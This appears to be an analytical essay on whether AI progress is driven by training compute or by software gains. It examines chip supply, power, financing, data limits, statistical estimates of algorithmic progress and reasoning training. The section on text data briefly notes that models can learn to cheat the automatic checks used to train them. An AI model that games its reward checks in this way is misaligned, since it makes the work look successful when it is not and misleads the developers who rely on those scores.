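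A single training run could still take a much larger share of the world's AI chips. Chip capacity is usually measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. An H100 running at 40% of its peak does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a 100-day run on the scale of Grok 4 would occupy about 145,000 of them. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, so such a run would have used less than 1% of them. If that share grew 1.4-fold a year, it would take more than six years to reach 10%.

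A developer can't devote all its chips to one training run, though. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to December 2025, when it had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. Roughly half of its compute in 2025 went to serving users. In 2024, the latest year with an estimate, most of the compute not used for serving went to experiments rather than final training runs. OpenAI could make a final run larger by giving up experiments or customers, but it relies on experiments to find coding advances and on customers to pay for its chips.

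Chip production also limits how fast the leading companies can grow together. OpenAI and Anthropic had perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In a scenario from Epoch AI, their combined share starts at 20%, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. Well before then, their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production. To keep quadrupling, the industry would then have to multiply its spending by about 2.7 each year (4 ÷ 1.49). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $7 trillion by 2029, or around 7% of the world's present output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

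### Why runs can't keep getting longer

A long training run has a hidden cost, because the developer commits to the chips and algorithms available when it starts. Someone who waits can begin with better ones and may overtake it. Suppose chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *g*, and a run must finish by a fixed date. A run of length *T* has to start *T* earlier, with technology that is worse by a factor of e^(−gT), so:

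**useful work ∝ T × e^(−gT)**

This is largest when T = 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, so *g* is ln 4.05, or about 1.4. The best run length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

At that point growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers added chips faster. Faster progress in algorithms can slow this growth, because it shortens the best length for a training run. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, that length would be under six months.

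### Buildings and power

The computing power of the largest AI site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. The largest is currently Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceX's AI division and has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100 chips. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027, when construction should catch up with the trend again. Meta's Hyperion is due to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028.

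Training runs could keep growing through a pause of a year or more at the largest sites. A developer that used all of Colossus 2 at 40% of its peak for nine months could complete a run of about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is nearly 30 times the compute of Grok 4, enough to stay on the fivefold trend until about mid-2027. Developers can also link several sites, but so far they have done so only for runs below the frontier.

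Electricity determines how fast data centres can be built. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Worldwide, AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares to the consumption of New York state. A one-gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so the sites that will open in 2028 are already planned or under construction.

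In the median scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), training compute grows 4.6-fold a year until 2030, when the largest cluster costs $200 billion. Shortages of power and chips then slow the growth in spending from about threefold a year to 20% a year. Spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion in the conservative scenario, for example because progress disappoints investors, and reaches $1 trillion in the aggressive one. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the current price of a one-gigawatt data centre at about $38 billion. At that price, $200 billion would buy about five gigawatts, nearly three times what OpenAI's entire fleet drew at the end of 2025.

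### Money

Spending has kept growing so far. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta's capital spending exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, up from the figure of about $640 billion they planned in January. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October because suppliers delivered capacity late, not because demand was weak.

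Epoch AI found that capital spending at these four companies and Oracle was growing by 70% a year, while the cash their businesses generate was growing by 23%. At those rates, spending would overtake cash in about the third quarter of 2026. The companies would then have to borrow, issue shares or draw on their savings to cover the difference, although all five are still profitable.

Lenders seem willing to fund further growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of that debt pays for chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The Information disagrees and says capital is becoming the main bottleneck. It cites a projection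 of data-centre demand for 2030 that would take close to $7 trillion to meet.

The Anthropic case supports Epoch AI's view only for the near term. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees $30 billion of the chip debt. Investors lent only $4.5 billion without that guarantee, at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. Google similarly backs the loans for the buildings. Suppliers can afford these guarantees while AI revenue is growing, but a single bad year would hurt the borrowers and their guarantors at the same time.

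Stock-market analysts expect a plateau. The consensus in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* has the largest companies' spending reach about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and stay near that level until 2030. If so, new capacity would grow only as fast as chips improve. The table shows how much each limit would slow the growth of training compute, with every row adding to the restrictions in the row above:

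| What happens | Growth a year | Time for a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Recent trend continues | 5× | 2.9 years |
| Runs stop getting longer | 3.6× | 3.6 years |
| The largest run stops taking a greater share of new chips | 2.5× | 5 years |
| Spending on chips stops rising | 1.5× | about 11 years |

All four rows show exponential growth, so the argument's first premise could stay true even if a dangerous system took four times as long to arrive. The analysts' plateau deserves some scepticism, because the companies raised their own forecasts for 2026 by about $80 billion in six months. But growth at the top row's rate depends on several conditions holding at once, and the limit on run length alone will probably end one of them within a few years.

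### Text

Pretraining requires data as well as chips. According to Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI estimates the stock of high-quality training text at about 300 trillion tokens and projects that developers will exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough text to train a model of 15 trillion parameters, which would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, training runs would reach that size around the beginning of 2028. Developers who train smaller models on more text per parameter would run out sooner. At 100 tokens per parameter, a training run would use the whole stock at about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which the same trend would reach at about the end of 2026.

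The usual reply is that models can write their own training data. Erdil points out that this also gives developers a new way to use compute. If a model writes ten versions of a solution and the developer keeps the best one, the writing takes 20 operations per parameter for each token kept. Training a model of the same size on that token takes another 6. The developer therefore uses more than four times as much compute per training token as training alone would take, without adding any parameters or human text. Reinforcement learning goes further by using tasks in place of text.

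These methods probably remove text as a hard limit on training compute, but they change what the added compute achieves. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula doesn't predict how much a model gains from training on its own selected answers or on a million programming exercises. Developers also have to invent the exercises, build the automatic checks and keep the model from learning to cheat them. A developer who has run out of text can keep multiplying training compute only by doing this sort of work, which counts as coding advances under all but the narrowest definition of the term.

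## Statistical estimates of how much progress came from compute and how much from software

Most experiments on algorithms use small models, because training a frontier model twice to compare two methods would cost too much. Statistical studies instead use models that developers have already released, comparing their training compute, release dates and scores. Among models released at about the same time, those with more compute usually score higher, which shows how much extra compute helps. Later models also usually score higher than earlier ones trained with similar compute, and researchers attribute that difference to software. They count better data as well as better algorithms as software progress, and measure it by how much less compute is needed each year to reach a given capability.

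The simplest version of the method picks one score and tracks how little compute developers needed to reach it each year. But Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress* found that estimates can differ about tenfold between an easy score and a hard one. If the score is easy, software seems to have added little, because early models could have reached it with a bit more compute. Software seems to account for nearly all the progress toward a hard score, which early models might never have reached with any amount of compute.

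Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold by fitting a scaling law to all the models at once, which in effect averages over thresholds. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that this fit needs a lot of good data, which is scarce, and assumes a particular scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly true.

### The standard estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used this approach on 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by loss on standard collections of text, such as Wikipedia articles. They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss and let parameters and data become more productive each year:

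**L = E + A/(N·e^(at))^α + B/(D·e^(bt))^β**

Here *t* is the number of years since a chosen starting date, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which software improves the use of parameters and data. If *a* were 0.7, a model would do as well as a model from the year before with twice as many parameters.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency each year (range 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold), usually rounded to threefold. They tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten best gave a similar median of 7.8 months but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

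Extending this trend from 2014 to 2023 gives the 22,000-fold gain that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tried to explain with component experiments. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew about 22 billionfold. On a logarithmic scale, training compute accounts for 6 of the 10.3 powers of ten, or 58%.

Ho and colleagues also divided up the fall in loss itself using Shapley values, which average each improvement's contribution over every possible order of adding the improvements. They attributed 60–95% of the fall to compute and 5–40% to algorithms. The algorithms' share was 41% between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM, but only 7% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3.

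These results support premise 2, but the 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation. No pair of models in the data shows even a 10,000-fold gain, because nobody trained a 2014 design with 2023 amounts of compute.

The statistical model also puts the transformer's gain at 6.6× for a training run of 10²² FLOP, far below the 352× that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from experiments for a run of nearly the same size. In the statistical model, the transformer could lower the loss only by a fixed proportion, so an advantage that grows with compute couldn't be captured. Ho and colleagues also tested versions in which the scaling exponents changed over time, and these fitted the data about as well. We therefore can't tell from the historical record whether software progress came from a steady flow of ideas or from a few whose benefits depend on scale.

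### Developers don't choose compute at random

The estimates rely on differences in how much compute developers used in the same year. If every developer had used the same amount in any given year, no statistical method could separate the effect of compute from that of software.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that differences in how much data and compute developers use are not random, because a developer tests its algorithms in small experiments before deciding how much to spend on the large run. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data and compute, statistical estimates attribute to compute some of the progress that came from software. If a developer with better algorithms can win with a smaller run and therefore spends less, the estimates attribute too much progress to software.

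Whitfill tested the method in a simulation that used the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' study. In the simulation, software made data 45% more productive each year. The method's estimate was only 16.5% when better algorithms tended to be paired with larger datasets (a correlation of 0.5), and 93% when they tended to be paired with smaller ones. The exact estimates depend on how much developers' algorithms differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

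Some evidence indicates which error is more likely. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, which kept the algorithm fixed, loss fell with data at an exponent of about 0.37. Ho and colleagues estimated an exponent of about 0.04. If selection explains the whole difference, Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of software progress about ninefold, and a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 13%. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two studies differ in many other ways, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their data.

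Developers differ in how efficiently they turn compute into performance. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated separate effects for compute, release period and developer. Small developers' models needed about 60 times as much compute as Microsoft's to reach the same score, but only 2.3 times as much as DeepSeek's. Even within one company, after allowing for release date, a model near the top of the efficiency range could be 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom.

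Progress shared by all developers totaled 7.5× between the first period and the last, or about 3.5× a year, which is close to the older estimate. Mertens and colleagues still attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, partly because the compute of the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold from Meta's Llama 2 70B in 2023 to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 2025.

That comparison exaggerates the role of compute. Llama 2 was the best model in the data for its period, but OpenAI had already released the much larger GPT-4. The 5,000-fold rise would also put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times the estimate for Grok 4. At the usual rate of fivefold a year, frontier compute would have grown about 13-fold in those nineteen months. With a 7.5-fold gain from shared software, compute would then account for a little under 60% of the logarithmic growth.

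### Newer estimates, and a wider range

Loss on Wikipedia text is only an indirect measure of the abilities people care about, but tests of those abilities go out of date quickly. A test that GPT-2 could partly pass is too easy to measure GPT-5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) addresses this by combining results from 38 tests and 179 models. No model had taken every test, but the sets of tests they took overlapped enough to place all the models and tests on one scale. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

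They then related a model's capability to its training compute:

**capability = k × ln(compute) + b**

The slope *k* is how much capability rises with each unit increase in the natural log of compute, and *b* is the quality of the software. Comparing models of different sizes within a single family, such as Llama 2, separates *k* from the effect of new algorithms, because the models share one recipe. The average slope was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To match a year of that improvement through compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute.

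By this estimate, fivefold growth in compute adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units of capability a year, and software adds 0.30. The total of 0.57 is close to the measured rise of 0.55 at the frontier. On these figures, software contributed slightly more than compute.

But the estimate depends on three families of four models each. The first two Llama families give software gains of 5× and 4× a year. Llama 3.1 gives 20×, because its larger versions improved less for each increase in compute, which leaves more of the progress to be attributed to software. Ho and Denain's team couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 was different. Using all models to estimate how much capabilities improve with compute lowers the figure to 2.7× or 3.5×, depending on which frontier models are included, while a simple regression on compute and date raises it to 20×. The team didn't have enough data to test whether software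 gains grow with scale.

Estimates of "catch-up", or how quickly developers learn to match an existing capability with less compute, are higher still. For each capability level, researchers plot the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fit a line. In a 2025 analysis, Aaron Scher found a median of 16× a year across capability levels and about 60× from a weighted average. Epoch AI reports that Scher's overall guess was 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

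Each of these lines is based on a handful of models, and some give absurd results, such as a rate of 30,000× a year at one capability level. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. If efficiency kept improving fivefold every month, the gain over a year would be 244-million-fold.

Catching up is also easier than advancing the frontier. A developer can distil a small model from a large one, and estimates of the small model's training compute usually leave out the compute used to train the large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute, but it could not have existed without the larger model. Catch-up rates are therefore useful for judging how fast a dangerous capability will spread to developers with less money, but much less useful for judging how soon any developer will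 first reach it.

In February 2026 Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 study and the ECI paper, reviewed all these estimates for Epoch AI. Ho's best guess was that software progress is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. This is higher than most of the central estimates, partly because it includes later stages of training, which the others capture poorly. Ho also questioned this figure because it implies that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released nearly six years apart, differ about a millionfold in efficiency, although their algorithms look fairly similar. In one direct comparison, a small OpenAI model from 2025, trained with the same amount of compute as GPT-3, beat it on a broad exam, which implies a gain of only 2–5× a year.

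### Compute's share of the progress

These rates determine whether compute or software has been the main driver. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software makes each unit of compute *g* times as productive, effective compute grows by 5 × *g*. Compute's share of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, is:

**share = ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln g)**

| Estimate | Software gain a year | Compute's share |
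|---|---|---|
| Small-scale experiment by Dwarkesh Podcast | 1.57× | 78% |
| Extrapolation from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments | 2.23× | 67% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 59% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 47% |
| Anson Ho's judgement, 2026 | 10× | 41% |

Compute contributes more to progress than software only if software gains are less than fivefold a year. Ho's 80% interval for software gains extends well above and below that rate, and compute's share of progress ranges from 70% at the low end of the interval to 29% at the high end. Claims that scale is or isn't the main driver of progress therefore rely on a number that nobody knows well.

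The share will also change if growth in compute slows. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as chip capacity grows, and software gains stayed at threefold, compute's share would be 45%. Software would then look like the main driver even though it had not improved any faster.

Even perfect data would not fully settle the split between compute and software, because some software gains appear only when compute grows. Suppose the true software gain is 2.23× a year, with 1.63× coming from running an old invention, such as the transformer, at ever larger scale, and the other 1.37× from new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues found a scale-dependent gain of about that size when they measured a series of transformers against LSTMs. Compute's share of progress is 67% if the old invention's growing advantage counts as software, and 87% if it counts as compute because no one had to invent anything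 new that year. Dividing that advantage equally between the two, as a Shapley calculation would, gives compute 77%.

The 87% is the most relevant of these figures because the growth argument is about how many new inventions developers need each year. But the extra compute was that productive only because someone had invented the transformer.

### Which abilities improve at fixed compute

Software progress also differs greatly between abilities, which a single rate cannot show. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, examined about 7,000 versions of open models on six tests. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated an "attainable score" that only the best 2% of models exceed. They fitted a curve to one period's models and checked whether it still held for the next period's.

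The old curve held up well on four of the tests, which covered graduate-level science, broad academic knowledge, multi-step reasoning about stories, and a mixed set of difficult tasks. The share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the expected 98%. Attainable scores kept rising on competition mathematics and rose somewhat on following instructions. With 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, the estimated attainable score was 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on the mathematics test.

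This is a fairly weak test of stability because each period lasts only three months. Software that improves threefold a year gains only about 1.3× in that time, which might barely change the scores. But Zhang and colleagues also tested 2,400 more models, released up to March 2026, and the old curves still described the best scores on most tests, with mathematics the main exception. A general software gain of 3× or 10× a year should have shown up in those scores by then.

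Other features of the study could explain part of the conflict. It covers only open models, while the strongest closed developers may have better methods. It also includes only the best models at each level of compute, so it doesn't measure improvement among the rest. The statistical studies can show rapid average progress if weaker developers are adopting techniques the best ones already used.

Small models nevertheless improved a great deal during these years. For models with 13 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable score rose from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, and from 3% to 94% on mathematics. The MMLU-Pro gain is compatible with a stable relationship between compute and scores, because developers trained later small models on far more text, which took more compute. In mathematics, better methods raised scores at the same level of compute.

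The rise in mathematics scores came mainly from models with a lot of pretraining compute, while the newest small-compute models showed little gain. We would expect this pattern from a scale-dependent advance, and here it appears in released models rather than tiny experimental ones. The results therefore give some support to both halves of the growth argument's second premise, but the support for each half comes from a different ability. Open-model developers have mostly needed more compute to raise scores on broad knowledge. For mathematics, they also needed new training methods, which worked best in models already trained with a lot of compute.

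### What the software gains consist of

The statistics measure software progress as whatever compute leaves unexplained, so they can't show what it consists of. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, sorts it into several kinds and makes rough guesses at their size:

| Kind of progress | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| The transformer, with well-chosen settings | Very large, and larger at greater scale |
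| Other improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 | Probably less than 10× in total, or about 30% a year |
| Methods that let models handle long texts | Probably very important, but no figure |
| Engineering for particular chips and set-ups | Perhaps 20× over a crude first version, with a ceiling |
| Better data | Important, but no general figure |
| New abilities, such as using tools or working at length | Not measurable as efficiency |

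Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and these numbers are informed guesses. They conflict with a 2025 claim by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that better algorithms and engineering bring a gain of about 4× a year. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counted some gains twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their peak speed, but this drops to 40% when the company buys more chips, because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If engineers then restore the 60%, the company may record a 1.5× software gain, but an outsider who sees more chips running at the usual 60% has already counted that gain as growth in compute.

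Correcting for this would raise compute's measured share, but the engineers still had to do the work.

Beren Millidge argues that most of the remaining gain came from data. One example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes this almost entirely to training data that is larger and much closer to what the tests measure. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data included huge numbers of synthetic problems in mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

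The example doesn't isolate the effect of data quality, because a larger dataset also means more training compute. A Dwarkesh Podcast experiment provides better evidence. It ran the comparison Beren had proposed and found a larger gain from data than from model recipes. Anson Ho adds that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that improvement, but a scale-dependent algorithm can't, because its gain grows only when compute does.

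Data may also be one reason estimates based on test scores tend to exceed the older estimate based on loss. Thousands of practice problems help a model pass a mathematics exam but hardly help it predict a Wikipedia article. Some of that gain could come merely from training models for the tests. Ho and Denain's team checked for this by comparing tests whose results the leading developers report with tests they don't report. Models did slightly better on the reported tests, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

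### Whether better data is a coding advance

Some work on data counts as software progress because it changes the training recipe, such as building a program to predict which web pages will improve a model. Other data work is closer to buying chips, because once a developer knows that worked solutions by experts improve a model, it can pay for more of them. Beren estimates that Surge AI and Scale AI, which supply such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers. Spending ten times as much on a known method is a form of scaling, even though it isn't counted in training compute.

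This supports the claim that few new ideas are needed, but weakens the claim that more compute will be enough. Extra chips improve a model across everything in its training data, whereas experts have to write examples for one subject at a time. This made Beren somewhat more sceptical that powerful AI was near. If developers must pay specialists to cover each skill, the models still lack people's general ability to learn, and covering every skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive.

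A dangerous system doesn't need every skill, however. Developers already spend heavily on programming examples and practice environments because customers want models that can write software, and much of what models learn from these also helps with hacking. Developers have no similar commercial reason to buy worked examples of how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

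## Reasoning training and agent software as new methods in released models

OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024 was close to a natural experiment for premise 2. If growth drives what models can do, capability should rise only when developers add scale. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI probably made o1, the first reasoning model, from GPT-4o with less than 20% more training compute. Yet OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American school students, while o1 solved 74%.

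### How a model learns from checked answers

In reasoning training, a developer gives the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as an equation with a known solution or a programming task with tests. The model writes several attempts, showing its working, and the program scores each one, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that the steps in successful attempts become more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. The process repeats with new problems.

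Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used batches of 48 mathematics problems with 16 attempts at each. Before some rescaling, every attempt earns:

**credit = score − average score on the same problem**

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a credit of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves sometimes but not always. Problems become less useful as the model gets better at solving them, and Khatri and colleagues got better results when they dropped every problem that the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

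Nobody has to grade the individual steps. A successful attempt may include a pointless detour, which the algorithm also rewards, but over many attempts, helpful steps appear more often in successful ones. According to OpenAI, o1 learned this way to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the first one failed.

### Why longer working pays off

A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token it writes, however hard the problem. It can do more arithmetic on a hard problem by writing out intermediate steps, and later steps can use the results of earlier ones. Correcting errors also helps a great deal on long tasks. In the earlier example of a 50-step attack, a model that is 99% reliable at each step would succeed about 60% of the time, or about 95% of the time if it caught and repaired nine in ten of its errors.

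Extra computing helped models without reasoning training much less. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score by only about four points. The same method raised o1's score from 74% to 83%, and using a learned scoring program to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%.

Estimates differ on how much of the gain comes from longer reasoning. Epoch AI compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and attributed about half of the gain to the training and half to longer reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), attributes most of it to longer reasoning, which in one early model was about 30 times the usual length. The split hardly matters for premise 2, because the training made the longer reasoning useful. It matters more for cost, since a developer pays for training once but for long answers on every use.

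### The change in the trend

Since September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year. Among models without reasoning training, Epoch AI finds a rise of 6 points a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150. Developers made that 20-point gain in fourteen months, whereas it would have taken more than three years at 6 points a year. The faster pace has continued, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reaching 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

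Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the acceleration was real by fitting several curves to four measures of capability and checking how well each predicted later models. On three measures, including the ECI and the time horizon, the best fit used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning tasks that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers hadn't aimed their training at such tasks, though the data also cover too short a period to be sure.

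The timing of the acceleration only loosely matches the arrival of reasoning training. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the ECI's acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1. Progress also sped up among models without reasoning training, whose best score rose from 128.8 for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 137.6 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or about 11 points a year. Something besides reasoning training must have contributed, unless the method was already helping ordinary models indirectly. In one known case of such indirect help, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, partly distilled its ordinary model V3 from an early version of its reasoning model, R1.

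In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training. It fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's ordinary models against their pretraining compute, used the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, and divided that by the compute GPT-4o had used. The gain was about 9× on difficult science questions. Across several tests and pairs of models, the central estimate was about 10×, with a range from 1× to 100×. Epoch AI thought this was plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer, at least on these tests, but that depends on which estimate for the transformer is right. The 2024 statistical study estimated 6.6×, while Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated 352× from experiments.

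### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI also tried the older approach with GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that the company ran 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days to train the model, which is roughly 1–6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% of peak speed. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the ECI, five points below o1, which had come out two months earlier. A data analyst at Epoch AI told Transformer that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*).

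Six months later GPT-5 scored 150, although it very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives an illustrative example in which a developer cuts pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million, keeps post-training at $2 million, and gets the same performance. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new training to GPT-4.5 and produced an even better model, but Epoch AI thinks that would have taken more experiments, time and training tasks than the company had under competitive pressure.

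GPT-5 is the clearest case against the idea that a better model needs a bigger training run. But the comparison with GPT-4.5 covers only the final runs. OpenAI's yearly spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion over the same period, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 if you include the experiments used to find a better method.

SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, goes further and reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base. If so, OpenAI's flagship models improved for eighteen months with no growth in pretraining. The factual-recall test suggests otherwise, with an estimate that GPT-5 is about five times GPT-4o's size. But its error bands overlap, and reasoning itself improves recall, so the test is inconclusive.

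### The case that this was still scaling

People who favour the growth argument can reasonably reply that the method is simple, relies on pretrained models and itself improves with compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. The method also depends on that pretraining. A model with random parameters would almost never reach a right answer, so nearly every credit would be zero.

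Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured how the gains from reinforcement learning depend on pretraining. They used chess, where it was practical to vary both stages. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, showed them worked examples, and then applied reinforcement learning to puzzles. Pretraining loss predicted how the models ranked after reinforcement learning, with a correlation of up to 0.99 in magnitude. Models that had seen more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. The best share of total compute to devote to reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. The link to pretraining also appeared in a language model trained on mathematics. Reasoning training therefore looks like a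 scale-dependent advance, which helps developers more if they have already scaled up.

It is harder to tell whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new or only makes existing skills more reliable, in which case pretraining deserves most of the credit. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on 48,000 mathematics problems and counted how many test problems each could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts. The trained model usually did better than the original on a single attempt but solved fewer problems over 1,024, which suggests it had become more reliable but less varied. On a planning task where the original model rarely succeeded, training raised one model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on single attempts and from 34% to 51% over 1,024.

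Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies in the written solutions. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that none of the original model's 16 answers to that question had used. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the original model would never have found these strategies. In chess, Shen and colleagues found that on hard puzzles, reinforcement learning raised correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three. On other puzzles, it made wrong moves more likely.

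The difference between a new skill and a more reliable one matters little in judging danger. Training that raises a model's success rate at a task from one in a thousand attempts to one in ten makes the ability usable, whether or not the model already had it.

### How far more reinforcement learning goes

Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 chip-hours to find out how scores grow with this kind of training. For a fixed model and set of problems, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

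**R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)**

*R* is the share of problems solved, R₀ is the share at the start, and *A* is the ceiling. *C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the amount that brings half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. With *B* at 2, close to the measured value, three times C_mid brings 90% of the possible gain and ten times brings 99%. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run predicted the second half well.

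Adding compute therefore eventually stops helping, and the developer has to raise the ceiling. One way is to use a larger model, which had a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller model's score with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Another is to improve the programming. In one set-up, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%, a gain that no amount of compute would have given the unrepaired version. The final recipe combined only existing ideas. Removing any single part from it barely changed the ceiling but made training less efficient.

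Other measurements show steadier growth. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that accuracy on the training tasks rose by the same amount with each doubling of reinforcement-learning steps, and that accuracy on unseen tasks also rose smoothly. Cheng and colleagues extended two runs to nearly twice the compute they had used to fit their curves. The run on mathematics alone kept following a similar logarithmic trend, while the one that included programming flattened. Evidently, a developer can't tell from a short run where performance will level off.

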